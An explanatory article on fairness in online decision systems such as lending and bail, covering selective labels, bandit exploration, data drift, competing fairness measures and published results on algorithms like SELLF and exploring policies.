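# Exploration, Data Drift and Fairness in Online Decision Systems

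## What does an online decision system learn from, and what can change around it?

A sequential decision system makes decisions on cases as they arrive and updates itself using the outcomes it observes. Lending, hiring, insurance and bail are the usual examples. Fairness researchers study whether such systems treat groups, such as the sexes or ethnic groups, alike and whether they continue to do so. This is harder than in a single round of prediction because the system usually observes outcomes only for the people it accepts, and the population it serves keeps changing. One remedy under study is exploration, which means making some decisions partly to learn from their outcomes.

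Much of the work on fairness in machine learning developed around a simpler task, in which a researcher takes a fixed data set with a recorded outcome for every case, fits a model to one part and tests it on the rest. The model's predictions cannot alter the data. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) call this "learning to predict" and contrast it with "learning to decide", in which researchers evaluate a whole way of deciding under the conditions it will meet in use. For example, a lender decides on this month's applicants, waits for repayments, and refits its model to the loans it made before deciding on next month's applicants, so its decisions produce the data it learns from.

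### A lender and its records

A hypothetical lender receives applications from 1,000 people each month, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and has money for 500 loans of equal size. Following Kilbertus and colleagues, we assume that a repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default loses c, and a refusal earns nothing. If an applicant repays with probability p, the expected payoff of lending is p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c. With c at 0.7, a repaid loan earns 0.3, a default loses 0.7, and lending is profitable on average only when the chance of repayment is above 70%.

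If the lender accepts half of each group, it learns 450 majority outcomes a month and 50 minority ones. If it accepts only a fifth of the minority and gives the spare loans to the majority, the count is 480 against 20. About the people it refuses it learns nothing. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, lay out the possibilities as four cells, of which the lender sees two:

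| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Loan granted | gain of 0.3, seen | loss of 0.7, seen |
| Loan refused | missed gain of 0.3, unseen | avoided loss of 0.7, unseen |

Selective labels are outcomes that can be observed only after one kind of decision. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, coined the term and illustrated it with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem from consulting for a microlending company where human loan officers made the decisions. When an officer had made a loan that a candidate model would have refused, repayment data showed which of them had been right. When the officer had refused a loan that the model would have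 made, there was no repayment data to check. Such records can test a proposal to lend less, but they are nearly useless for testing a proposal to lend more, which is what matters to people with little credit history.

The rule that turns a person's data into a decision is a policy. In its general form it gives a probability: π(x, z) is the chance of a loan for someone with features x, such as income and credit history, in group z. The common practice is a threshold policy, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The lender estimates each applicant's chance of repayment and grants the loan if the estimate reaches c. If the estimates were perfect, no other policy would earn more. But they come from records that an earlier policy, π₀, has shaped. Kilbertus and colleagues write the distribution of those records as

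P₀(x, z, y) ∝ P(y ∣ x, z) · π₀(x, z) · P(x, z),

where y is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. A kind of applicant turns up in the records as often as such people apply, multiplied by the policy's chance of accepting them. Where that chance is zero the records hold nobody, however many apply and however long the lender waits.

### Exploring, and what it costs

Exploitation means taking the decision that looks best on present evidence. The multi-armed bandit is the standard model of the tension between exploitation and exploration. It is named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version with K options, or arms, and T rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks one arm and sees a reward drawn from that arm's fixed but unknown distribution. It does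 not see the rewards the other arms would have given. Lending fits this model with two arms, "grant" and "refuse", but refusing always gives a reward of zero, so the algorithm learns only from granting.

Because applicants differ, no single arm is right for all of them. A contextual bandit therefore adds a context, here the applicant's data, which the algorithm receives before it chooses an arm. The algorithm must then learn a policy that maps contexts to arms.

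Regret measures how well an algorithm does. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, aₜ for the arm chosen in round t, and μ_best for the highest mean. Then

R(T) = T · μ_best − Σₜ μ(aₜ),

the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Suppose some type of applicant repays 75% of the time. Each loan to such a person is worth 0.05 on average, and a lender that refuses 200 of them has a regret of 10. The lender cannot read this figure off its books, since it depends on a repayment rate the lender never learned. Regret is a yardstick for the analyst, who asks how large it can grow at worst.

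One family of rules explores by optimism. An upper-confidence-bound rule scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the arm with the highest score. In the version Slivkins gives, the bonus is √(2 log T / nₜ(a)), where nₜ(a) counts how often the algorithm has tried arm a. An arm can score high because its average reward is high or because it has had few trials, and both are reasons to try it. Lee and colleagues give a form suited to loans, which grants a loan if the estimated chance of repayment plus the half-width of its confidence interval is above the threshold.

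Suppose a majority applicant and a minority applicant each have an estimated 65% chance of repaying, and a plain threshold policy refuses both. An optimistic policy instead decides by the top of a simple 95% interval around each estimate. The majority applicant's estimate rests on 450 past loans, so the interval extends about 4 points either way, and the optimistic figure of 69% is still too low for a loan. The minority applicant's estimate rests on 50 loans, so the interval extends 13 points, and the optimistic figure of 78% is high enough. If similar applicants do repay 65% of the time, the interval narrows as outcomes come in, and the lender stops lending to them after about 350 loans in total. The 300 extra loans will have cost the lender 15 units, as much as 21 defaults. If they repay 75% of the time, the lender gains customers that the plain policy would have kept refusing.

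The choice of bonus size matters. With T at 10,000, Slivkins's formula gives bonuses of 20 and 61 points instead of 4 and 13, and both applicants get the loan. The bonuses are this large because the bounds have to hold for every arm in every round at once.

The other simple approach is to randomise. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the algorithm picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the best average. With ε at 0.1 and two arms, an applicant whom the lender would have refused has a 5% chance of a loan. An applicant whom it would have accepted has a 5% chance of refusal, which has no benefit because the lender learns nothing from refusing. The policies that Kilbertus and colleagues propose avoid these refusals. Lee and colleagues describe them as approving everyone the model rates as profitable and randomising only among the rest.

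Random exploration does not direct more loans to groups with little data. If 450 majority and 50 minority applicants fall below the line each month, a 5% chance of approval yields 22 or 23 new majority outcomes and two or three minority ones, the same nine-to-one ratio as before. The optimistic rule directs its loans to where the intervals are wide. Adapting exploration in this way can also reduce regret. Slivkins shows that the worst-case regret of epsilon-greedy over T rounds grows no faster than about T to the power 2/3, while rules that adapt their exploration to the rewards seen so far can limit it to about √T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 464 and 100. Both assume that each arm's reward distribution never changes.

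### Two kinds of drift, and two causes

Borrowers and their circumstances change. Statisticians classify these changes by factoring the joint distribution of features x and outcomes y as P(x, y) = P(y ∣ x) · P(x).

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of people who apply, while P(y ∣ x) stays the same. For example, a new college might open near the lender, so that many more young people with short credit histories apply, though such people repay as often as before. Concept drift is a change in P(y ∣ x), the relationship between people's data and outcomes. For example, if rents rise steeply, applicants with the same income and credit score might default more often than before. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track students' learning, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(y ∣ x) is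 what a predictive model estimates.

Usage of the term "concept drift" varies. *CaDrift* (2026) follows a convention that includes both covariate shift, called "virtual" drift, and a change in P(y ∣ x), called "real" drift. It also classifies drift by how it unfolds over time. Abrupt drift happens in a single step, gradual drift has a period when old and new patterns coexist, incremental drift moves slightly at every step, and recurrent drift brings back an old pattern.

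Real data can mix the two kinds of change so that they mask each other. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, used public data from the mortgage company Fannie Mae to compare American mortgages from the second quarter of 2006, before the financial crisis, with those from the second quarter of 2010, after it. The overall default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58%, and the rate among borrowers with credit scores below 706 fell from 6.36% to 2.77%. A model fitted to the 2006 loans predicted a rate of only 2.4% for the low-score borrowers of 2010, below the actual 2.77%. They interpret this to mean that lenders had become more selective, which lowered the raw rate, while the risk for a borrower with given characteristics had risen. The gap between the predicted and actual rates is small, and differences that the data do not record could explain part of it.

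The data in this example cover only mortgages that lenders granted, so stricter lending could have changed the mix of borrowers even if the same people had applied in both years. In a lender's own records, a change of policy can therefore look like a change in the population.

Drift can come from outside the system or from the system's own decisions. Outside drift would occur whatever the system decided. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a pandemic and a financial crisis as examples. As an example of decision-caused drift, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a hospital triage tool that alters which patients arrive, while the link between their symptoms and their illnesses stays the same. For lending, Zhang and Liu (2020) note in *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* that a borrower's credit score drops after a default. A lender that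 makes many risky loans to one group can therefore lower that group's scores, and it sees the lower scores when members of the group next apply. This is one form of feedback loop, a cycle in which decisions shape the data behind later decisions.

Most real drift has both causes, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put them into one formula. If θ is the model in use at time t, the data that follow come from

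Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Pₜ.

Here D(θ) is the population as it responds to the model, Pₜ is a distribution that changes for outside reasons, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of the two. At αₜ = 0 the model's decisions cause all the drift, and at αₜ = 1 outside factors cause all of it. A lender that sees its applicants' scores fall cannot infer αₜ directly from that drop.

Drift also affects how regret should be measured. Regret as defined above compares the lender with the best single choice for the whole period, but the best choice can change when conditions do. Suppose a type of applicant repays 75% of the time for the first 500 applications and 65% for the next 500. A lender that accepts them all gains 25 and then loses 25, ending at zero. Always refusing also yields zero, so the lender has no regret under this definition. But a lender that accepted the first 500 and refused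 the rest would have gained 25. Dynamic regret, which Lee and Zrnic use, compares the lender with the best option at each moment.

### Four measures of fairness

Let A be 1 if the lender grants the loan, Y be 1 if the applicant would repay, and Z be 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. Each measure below requires a quantity to be equal for Z = 1 and Z = 0. The difference in that quantity between the two groups at time t is the disparity, Δₜ. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) requires the size of Δₜ to stay within a small tolerance at every step.

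To illustrate the measures, suppose we knew which of one month's applicants would repay a loan if they received one. Of the 900 majority applicants, 630 would repay. The lender accepts 450 of the 900, including 405 who would repay. Of the 100 minority applicants, 60 would repay. The lender accepts 50 of the 100, including 35 who would repay.

| Measure | Quantity to equalise | In words | Majority | Minority |
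|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(A = 1 ∣ Z) | share of applicants who get a loan | 50% | 50% |
| Equality of opportunity | P(A = 1 ∣ Y = 1, Z) | share of those who would repay who get a loan | 64% | 58% |
| Accuracy parity | P(A = Y ∣ Z) | share of applicants for whom the decision matches the outcome | 70% | 60% |
| Qualification parity | P(Y = 1 ∣ Z) | share of applicants who would repay | 70% | 60% |

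The lender satisfies demographic parity exactly and misses the other three. Better prediction would not resolve the conflict. A lender that granted loans to everyone who would repay and nobody else would score 100% for both groups on equality of opportunity and accuracy, but would fail demographic parity by ten points. Zhang and Liu note that many fairness measures are incompatible, so choosing among them means deciding what the lender owes to whom.

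Unlike the other measures in the list, qualification parity describes the applicants rather than the decisions. Nothing the lender does this month can change this month's figure. It matters in a sequential setting because loans, defaults and refusals can change who is able to repay later.

The lender can compute only one of the four measures, demographic parity, from its own records. The others require the number of refused applicants who would have repaid (225 in the majority and 25 in the minority), which is in the half of the table the lender cannot see. Counting only accepted applicants does not solve the problem. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that any lender would then achieve perfect equality of opportunity, because every applicant counted in either group was accepted.

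## Why does passing a fairness test once not settle the matter?

Lee and colleagues argue that drift, and models that hold up poorly for some subgroups, are a bigger problem in sequential decisions than in one-off prediction. They don't test this, since their simulations vary the bias in the data but not the drift. There are still good reasons to believe it: a lender can check its decisions only against the outcomes of people it accepted, the population may change after the check, and the decisions themselves affect both the next applicants and what the lender knows about them.

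Equality of opportunity always looks perfect among accepted people. Other measures can mislead in less obvious ways. In the example above, 90% of accepted majority applicants repay, against 70% of accepted minority applicants. If the lender turned away 11 of the 15 minority borrowers who default, the minority figure would also rise to about 90% (35 of 39). The two groups would then look equally qualified in the lender's records, though the gap among all applicants would still be ten points. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, for all three measures that depend on outcomes, zero disparity among accepted people does not guarantee zero disparity in the population. They also warn that an algorithm trained to reduce disparity among accepted people can learn to mask disparity in the population.

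### Filling in the missing outcomes

An obvious repair is to predict the outcomes that nobody saw. The lender takes the actual outcome for each person it accepted and a model's prediction for each person it refused, and computes the disparity as if the data were complete. Valdrighi and colleagues call the result the observed disparity and work out how far it can be from the truth. Let r be the share of a group that the lender refuses, and e the model's average error on those people, meaning their predicted repayment rate minus their actual one. With 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, qualification parity gives

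observed disparity = true disparity + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀).

Predictions replace outcomes only for refused people, so each group's figure is off by the model's average error on them times the share refused. Suppose the two groups are equally likely to repay. The lender refuses 30% of the majority, and its model is right about them on average (r₁ = 0.3, e₁ = 0). It refuses 70% of the minority, and its model underrates them by 20 points (r₀ = 0.7, e₀ = −0.2). The extra term is 0 − (0.7 × −0.2) = 0.14, so the lender measures a 14-point gap that doesn't exist. If the model had overrated the refused minority applicants by 20 points, the lender would have missed a real gap of 14 points.

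For accuracy parity, the extra term has the opposite sign. A refusal counts as correct if the applicant would have defaulted, so a model that underestimates how likely refused applicants are to repay makes the refusals look more accurate than they are. For equality of opportunity, filling in the data multiplies each group's true rate by 1 − r·e/q, where q is the share of the group that would repay according to the filled-in data.

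The lender with 1,000 applicants refused 50 minority applicants, of whom 25 would have repaid. Suppose its model predicts only 15 repayments among those 50, while its predictions for majority applicants are correct on average.

| Measure | True gap, majority minus minority | Gap after filling in |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification parity | 10 points | 20 points |
| Accuracy parity | 10 points | 0 |
| Equality of opportunity | 6 points | −6 points |

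A single error makes the minority look less creditworthy and the lender look fairer than they really are. When fairness is measured by equality of opportunity, the minority even appears to have the advantage.

Drift can change e without leaving a trace in the lender's records. Suppose the model correctly predicts that half of the refused minority applicants would repay, and then a new employer raises that share to 70%. The model still predicts 50%, so e₀ falls from 0 to −0.2. If the change affects only the kinds of people the lender refuses, no repayment or default will reveal it. A shift in who applies can also lower e. If the model underrates people with short credit histories and more of them apply, e falls even though nobody's chance of repaying has changed. The lender can at least see that its applicants are different in this case.

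The lender can also increase the distortion by tightening its rules. If it refuses 70% of the minority instead of 50%, and e₀ stays at −0.2, the distortion in the minority's figure grows from 10 points to 14.

For qualification and accuracy parity, the true disparity is guaranteed to stay within a tolerance ω if the observed disparity and the extra term, e, each stay within ω/2. (The condition for equality of opportunity is stricter.) But e depends on unseen outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from accepted people by inverse propensity weighting, which gives an accepted person more weight if people like them are more common among the refused. If some type of applicant makes up 10% of the refused and 2% of the accepted, each accepted person of that type counts five times. They then add a margin for uncertainty, which grows with the mismatch between accepted and refused people and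 shrinks slowly as the lender accepts more of the group. In the theorem they adapt, the margin falls roughly as the number of accepted people to the power −3/8, so halving it requires accepting more than six times as many people.

This guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Anyone the current policy might refuse must have had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy (overlap). The relationship between people's data and their outcomes must also stay the same, so that old loans are still good evidence about today's applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest retraining periodically where conditions change. The proof also has a gap. The margin as stated limits only how far the model overrates refused people, but the final theorem also needs a limit on underrating, the error that keeps creditworthy people out. Applying the same bound with the sign reversed should fix this.

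### SELLF and an agent that sees every label

Valdrighi and colleagues build these conditions into a learning algorithm called SELLF. It extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that improves a policy in small steps to increase its total reward over time. In each cycle, SELLF makes a batch of decisions, fills in the outcomes of refused people, retrains its predictor on everyone accepted so far, and adjusts the policy. The adjustment weighs reward against two penalties. One applies when the observed disparity exceeds ω/2. The other is large when the policy refuses kinds of people it has seldom accepted, which makes the algorithm explore. Without the second penalty, the largest weight on any type of person in the disadvantaged group rose above 150 in a lending test, against about 10 in the other group, so a handful of borrowers could determine the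 estimate for everyone the lender refused.

The tests used three simulations, which draw their starting populations from real data and assume how people change afterwards:

- In lending, applicants have a credit score from 1 to 10, which rises by one after a repayment and falls by one after a default.
- In bail, the algorithm knows a defendant's age and number of prior offences, and a released defendant who reoffends gains another prior.
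- In school admission, based on Brazil's national exam, a place on a preparatory course raises a student's chance of passing later.

The tolerance was 0.05. The table gives each algorithm's average disparity and, in brackets, its final resources after starting with 1,000. POCAR is an earlier method that penalises disparity. One version of POCAR measured disparity only among accepted people, and the other had access to every label, including those of refused people.

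| Algorithm | Lending, equality of opportunity | Bail, accuracy parity | School, qualification parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 0.38 (1,625) | 0.09 (999) | 0.15 (1,220) |
| POCAR, accepted people only | 0.37 (1,627) | 0.06 (839) | 0.14 (1,203) |
| POCAR, all labels | 0.05 (1,157) | 0.08 (920) | 0.12 (1,069) |
| SELLF | 0.03 (1,246) | 0.05 (991) | 0.12 (1,132) |

In lending, the version of POCAR limited to accepted people did no better than plain PPO, because the disparity it was meant to reduce was always zero. SELLF reduced the true disparity to 0.03 without using the outcomes of anyone who was refused, but it gained only 246, compared with 625 for PPO. It still earned more than the agent with all the labels, which Valdrighi and colleagues attribute to SELLF accepting more people. That agent is a useful comparison, but its results are not an upper limit for SELLF, because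 it is a different algorithm with better information.

The other results are more mixed. In the bail simulation, every algorithm in the table ended with less than it started with, so refusing everyone would have worked better. When the fairness measure there was equality of opportunity, two methods, including a variant of SELLF, learned to release almost nobody and had zero disparity. In school admission, no algorithm brought the disparity within the tolerance. In lending with qualification parity, the gap began at 0.43, and every main method, including the one with all the labels, averaged 0.42. Exploration can also widen a gap while improving the measurement of it. In lending with accuracy parity, SELLF had a larger disparity than plain PPO (0.07 against 0.04), and its disparity rose from 0.05 to 0.08 during the run. Valdrighi and colleagues suspect that it was approving too many people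 who then defaulted.

A variant of SELLF without perfect overlap, which refused outright anyone with less than a 25% chance of acceptance, still met the tolerance in lending and bail. However, the researchers trained each algorithm only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. The simulations also provide little evidence about drift from outside causes. Apart from the ageing of the school applicants, the changes result from people's decisions and outcomes inside the simulation, and the link between data and outcomes stays fixed.

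### When the tested population changes

Even a lender that saw every outcome would need to repeat its fairness test. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out which test results still hold after one common kind of change. In this change, the share of people who would repay shifts, perhaps by different amounts in different groups, but within each group the features of those who would repay and those who would default keep the same distributions. This alters both P(x) and P(y ∣ x), so it is neither pure covariate shift nor pure concept drift.

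If the policy stays fixed, a person who would repay has the same chance of a loan after the change as before it, so equality of opportunity carries over. Demographic parity generally does not. A group's acceptance rate is

p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR,

where p is the share who would repay, TPR (the true positive rate) is their chance of a loan, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the chance for those who would default. For the minority in the example, p is 60%, TPR is 58.3% and FPR is 37.5%, which gives an acceptance rate of 50%. If a recession lowers p to 40%, the acceptance rate falls to 45.8%. If the majority stays at 50%, a gap of four points has opened although the lender has changed nothing.

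Asiaee and Aryan prove that a policy can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift only if it accepts good and bad risks at the same rate, which makes it useless, or if the groups' repayment shares change in one exact ratio. For this lender, the minority's share would have to move 2.3 points for every point the majority's moved. The share of accepted borrowers who repay also drifts. The lender can compute both of these drifting figures from its own records, but it cannot compute equality of opportunity, which is stable under this kind of shift.

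Real changes need not follow this pattern. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that the racial gap in equality of opportunity ranged from about 1 to 8 points across test years, while the gap in acceptance rates ranged from 1 to 3. The swings were largest in 2020–2021, when the study simulated a recession. Unless the model changed when it was refitted, the drift must have changed more than the share of each group that repays.

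Hospital records make it easier to isolate the effects of a changing population. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used data on 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Selective labels cannot explain their findings, because they had outcomes regardless of what the models predicted. Nor can feedback from the models, which were run on past records and could not have affected anyone's care.

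The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. The gap between Black and white patients widened for pneumonia but stayed stable for readmission, even though the readmission model deteriorated most overall. A fall in overall accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show whether fairness has changed.

Davis and colleagues also tested versions that recalibrated whenever the match between predicted and actual risk worsened across the whole population. This returned the accuracy gap between women and men to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for mortality and made no difference for pneumonia. In the pneumonia model, calibration had worsened for men but not for women, which narrowed the calibration gap between them. Recalibration helped men more and restored that gap. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so an update aimed at the average patient mostly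 fits men. The study was exploratory and did not correct for testing many trends, but it gives little support to the idea that routine updating will keep a model fair.

### Every step, on average, or at the end

A lender that must test repeatedly also has to decide which series of results would count as fair. Valdrighi and colleagues require the disparity to stay within the tolerance at every step. Lee and colleagues also favour checking fairness at each step, partly because a temporarily unfair decision may break discrimination law even if later decisions make up for it.

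Other definitions add up results over time. *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (2023) uses cumulative differences in acceptance rates and in equality of opportunity, with a decay factor that controls how much earlier results count. Averages suit noisy data, since a small group's monthly figures can vary a lot by chance. But gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If a lender favours the majority by ten points one year and the minority by ten points the next, its average disparity is zero, but this does not help the people it wrongly refused in the first year.

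How approval rates are averaged over time also matters. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure called the long-term benefit rate, which divides the total number of qualified people accepted over a period by the total number who qualified. Suppose a lender approves 90 of 100 creditworthy majority applicants in one month and 1 of 10 in the next, while it approves 10 of 100 creditworthy minority applicants in the first month and 9 of 10 in the second. The average of the two monthly rates is 50% for both groups. Over the two months combined, however, the lender approved 83% of creditworthy majority applicants and only 17% of creditworthy minority applicants. Drift in who applies makes such cases more likely, because it changes how many people each month's rate represents.

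A third approach, taken by Hu and Zhang (2022) in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, aims for a model that is fair at a chosen later stage. Gohar and colleagues describe a related goal, K-step tier balancing, which is met when people's underlying qualifications no longer depend on their group after K rounds of decisions. Such targets make sense when a gap cannot close at once. In the lending simulation, for example, no policy could have brought the gap of 0.43 within 0.05 on the first day. But these targets permit unfair decisions before the chosen stage, and drift may reopen the gap afterwards. Gohar and colleagues note that the tension between fairness at each step and fairness at the end needs more study.

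### Similar people on different dates

All of these definitions compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires similar treatment for similar people, and in a sequential system they may apply years apart. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, study two versions. Let xₜ be the size of the loan given at time t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d the distance between two applicants' data. Fairness across time requires

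|xₜ − xₛ| ≤ K · d(cₜ, cₛ)

for any two times t and s, where cₜ is the data of the person who applies at time t and K sets how much difference in treatment a given difference in data can justify. Identical applicants must always get identical loans. Suppose a bank enters a new market without knowing whether young people are good or bad risks. Whatever it lends to its first 18-year-old applicant, it must lend to every otherwise identical 18-year-old after that. Gupta and Kamble prove that, except in trivial cases, regret then grows in proportion to the number of applicants, because the bank has to repeat its early mistakes for ever.

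Their alternative, fairness in hindsight, requires only that xₜ ≥ xₛ − K · d(cₜ, cₛ) for every earlier time s. A later applicant may get a much better decision than a similar earlier one, but not a much worse one. They compare this with legal precedent, which binds later rulings but does not reopen earlier ones.

This version leaves room to learn. The CAFE algorithm gives everyone the same small loan until it is confident about who repays, then offers larger loans where justified. The bank learns little from very small first loans, because few people default on them, but a larger first loan commits it to lending at least that much to everyone, including people it later identifies as bad risks. With a well-chosen amount, regret grows more slowly than the number of applicants, so the average regret per applicant tends to zero.

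That result assumes that conditions don't change. In the earlier example, the applicants' repayment rate falls from 75% to 65% after the first 500, so a gain of 25 is followed by a loss of 25. Under either of Gupta and Kamble's rules, a lender that gave full loans to the first 500 must keep lending to identical applicants and take that loss. If repayment had instead risen from 65% to 75%, a lender that had refused the first 500 could start lending under fairness in hindsight, but not under fairness across time.

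A time limit reduces the conflict. Heidari and Krause (2018), in *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making*, require similar outcomes for similar people only if they arrive in the same period. With periods of 200 applications, the lender in the example would have to keep lending until application 600, which would cost it 5 instead of 25. However, applicants 600 and 601 could be identical on paper and get opposite decisions. The periods also have to be separate blocks, because if the rule covered any two identical applicants who arrived within 200 applications of each other, each decision would determine the next and the lender could never change its decision.

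Whether it is fair to change a decision rule over time depends largely on what "similar" means. If it means having the same data, a lender that stops lending when repayment falls is treating similar people differently. If it means having the same chance of repaying, the earlier and later applicants' chances differ by ten points, so the fairness rule may allow different decisions. Without concept drift, the two definitions could agree, because the same data would always imply the same chance. The second definition makes it easier to keep decisions accurate, but it requires evidence that people's chances have changed. A lender gets that evidence automatically when its own borrowers start to default more often. If people it refuses become more likely to repay, it will find out only by lending to some of them.

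## How do past decisions hide a group from the system?

A lender can remain wrong about the people it refuses even if their chances of repaying never change. Suppose minority applicants of a certain type repay 75% of the time, enough to make lending to them profitable when c is 0.7. The lender does not know this, so it makes ten trial loans, and by bad luck only six borrowers repay. Its estimate is now 60%, which is below the threshold, so it refuses the next applicant of this type. Because it cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, its estimate stays at 60% and it refuses every later applicant of this type too.

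Small samples often underestimate a group's repayment rate. If the true rate is 75%, ten trial loans have a 22% chance of producing six or fewer repayments, which puts the estimate below 70%. With 90 trial loans to majority applicants who repay at the same rate, the chance of an estimate below 70% is about 11%.

When a lender overestimates how often a group repays, the error tends to disappear. If applicants who repay only 65% of the time begin with eight repayments out of ten, the lender keeps lending to them, and later defaults bring the estimate down. Underestimates tend to last, because decision-makers stop choosing the group and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Komiyama and Noda (2020) call this perpetual underestimation in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*.

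### Why retraining may not help

A lender might hope to fix such errors by refitting its model every month. Kilbertus and colleagues prove two results about when this fails. They judge a policy by

v(π) = u(π) − (λ/2) · (b₀(π) − b₁(π))²,

where u is the expected payoff per applicant, b₀ and b₁ are the two groups' acceptance rates, and λ sets how heavily a gap between those rates counts.

The first result, Proposition 1, concerns a single refit. Suppose a set V of applicants would repay often enough to deserve loans, so that P(Y = 1 ∣ V) ≥ c, but the records produced by the first policy put them below the threshold, so that P₀(Y = 1 ∣ V) < c. Then among the threshold policies that look best on those records, at least one, π̂, is worse in the population than the best policy π*:

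v(π̂) < v(π*).

In the proof, V is a group of people whom the first policy refuses outright. The records include nobody from V, so a model that rates these people at 60% and one that rates them at 80% fit the data equally well. The lender therefore cannot use its data to rule out the wrong model, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that the lender will pick it.

Models extrapolate from the people in the records to those who are missing, sometimes correctly. Kilbertus and colleagues illustrate this with American credit scores from 300 to 820, in a simulated population that is 80% white and 20% Black. A new bank doesn't know how scores relate to repayment, so it first lends to everyone above some cut-off. It then fits a standard model (logistic regression) to the repayments and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%. The simulation drew 10,000 scores for each starting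 cut-off, so a shortage of applicants cannot explain the results.

Lenient starting cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal rules. Cut-offs of 650 or more led to essentially useless rules, because the model extrapolated badly to scores missing from its training data. Yet the rules from harsh cut-offs satisfied demographic parity. A lender that refuses everybody also satisfies it, so equal acceptance rates don't show that a lender has learned who repays.

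The second result, Proposition 2, covers repeated retraining. An update is "non-exploring" if it accepts nobody whom the old policy would have refused. Suppose the first policy is stricter than the best one, and let δₜ be the largest chance that the update in round t does accept some such people. After T rounds, the chance that the lender still hasn't reached the best policy is at least

1 − (δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_T).

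If each monthly update has a 0.1% chance of correcting the lender's error, the probability that the lender is still wrong after a year is at least 98.8%. This lower bound weakens as the chances add up, and at 1% a month it falls to zero after 100 updates.

Learning methods that change a rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data naturally produce non-exploring updates. If a very strict lender's borrowers all repay, the data contain no mistakes and the rule never changes, no matter how many good customers the lender turns away. Real lenders do see defaults, so their rules will change, but defaults are a reason to tighten a rule rather than loosen it.

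### Accepting clear cases and randomising the rest

An exploring policy avoids this problem by giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance, so that π₀(x, z) > 0 for all x and z. A fixed schedule can do this without randomness, for example by accepting every hundredth applicant, provided every kind of applicant can be among those accepted.

The lender can then correct for the uneven chances by inverse propensity weighting, which here gives each accepted person a weight of 1/π₀. Before trying a new policy π, it can estimate the payoff per applicant from the old policy's records:

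û(π) = (1/n) · Σ π(xᵢ, zᵢ) · (yᵢ − c) / π₀(xᵢ, zᵢ),

where the sum runs over the accepted people and n is the number of applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data from any exploring policy are enough, in principle, to get as close as one likes to the best possible value of v. The proof uses policies that accept everyone the best policy would accept and everyone else with probability 1/m. As m grows, the cost of the extra loans shrinks towards zero.

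This result assumes unlimited data. At an acceptance chance of 1%, each accepted borrower represents 100 applicants, so one unexpected default can swing the estimate. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge this problem and update the policy in stages, so that each version learns from data that a fairly similar version collected.

Their semi-logistic policy gives each applicant a score s, a weighted sum of the applicant's features, and sets the chance of a loan to

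π = 1 if s ≥ 0, and π = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) if s < 0.

Applicants above the line always get a loan. Just below the line, the chance drops to 50%, then falls smoothly to 27% at a score of −1, 5% at −3 and 0.7% at −5. A fully logistic policy applies the below-the-line formula to everyone, so it would also refuse 27% of applicants with a score of +1.

An applicant's chance of getting a loan never reaches zero, which is enough for the proof, but it can be arbitrarily small. If ten minority applicants a month have scores of −5, the lender makes them about one loan every 15 months. A group that starts with a very low score could therefore wait years for a correction.

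Kilbertus and colleagues compared exploring policies with threshold rules that they refitted after every round. Each test ran for 200 rounds with no penalty for unfairness (λ = 0), and the results are medians over 30 runs.

| Test | Cases per round | Refitted threshold rule | Exploring policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented score; chance of a good outcome rises steadily | 32,768 | stuck at too high a cut-off | found the best cut-off |
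| Invented score; two separate bands of good risks | 4,096 | stuck near a score of 5, with no data below 4 | found the best single cut-off |
| Criminal records from Florida | 4,096 | slightly ahead at first | higher total payoff after round 100 |

In the first test, the threshold rule processed more than six million cases without finding the right cut-off. Its model fitted the high scores well but never received data on the low ones. The third test used records of people whom officials in Broward County had screened with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In that test, the exploring policies soon made up for what they lost by experimenting, and the gap in acceptance rates between white people and others was smaller throughout than under the threshold rule.

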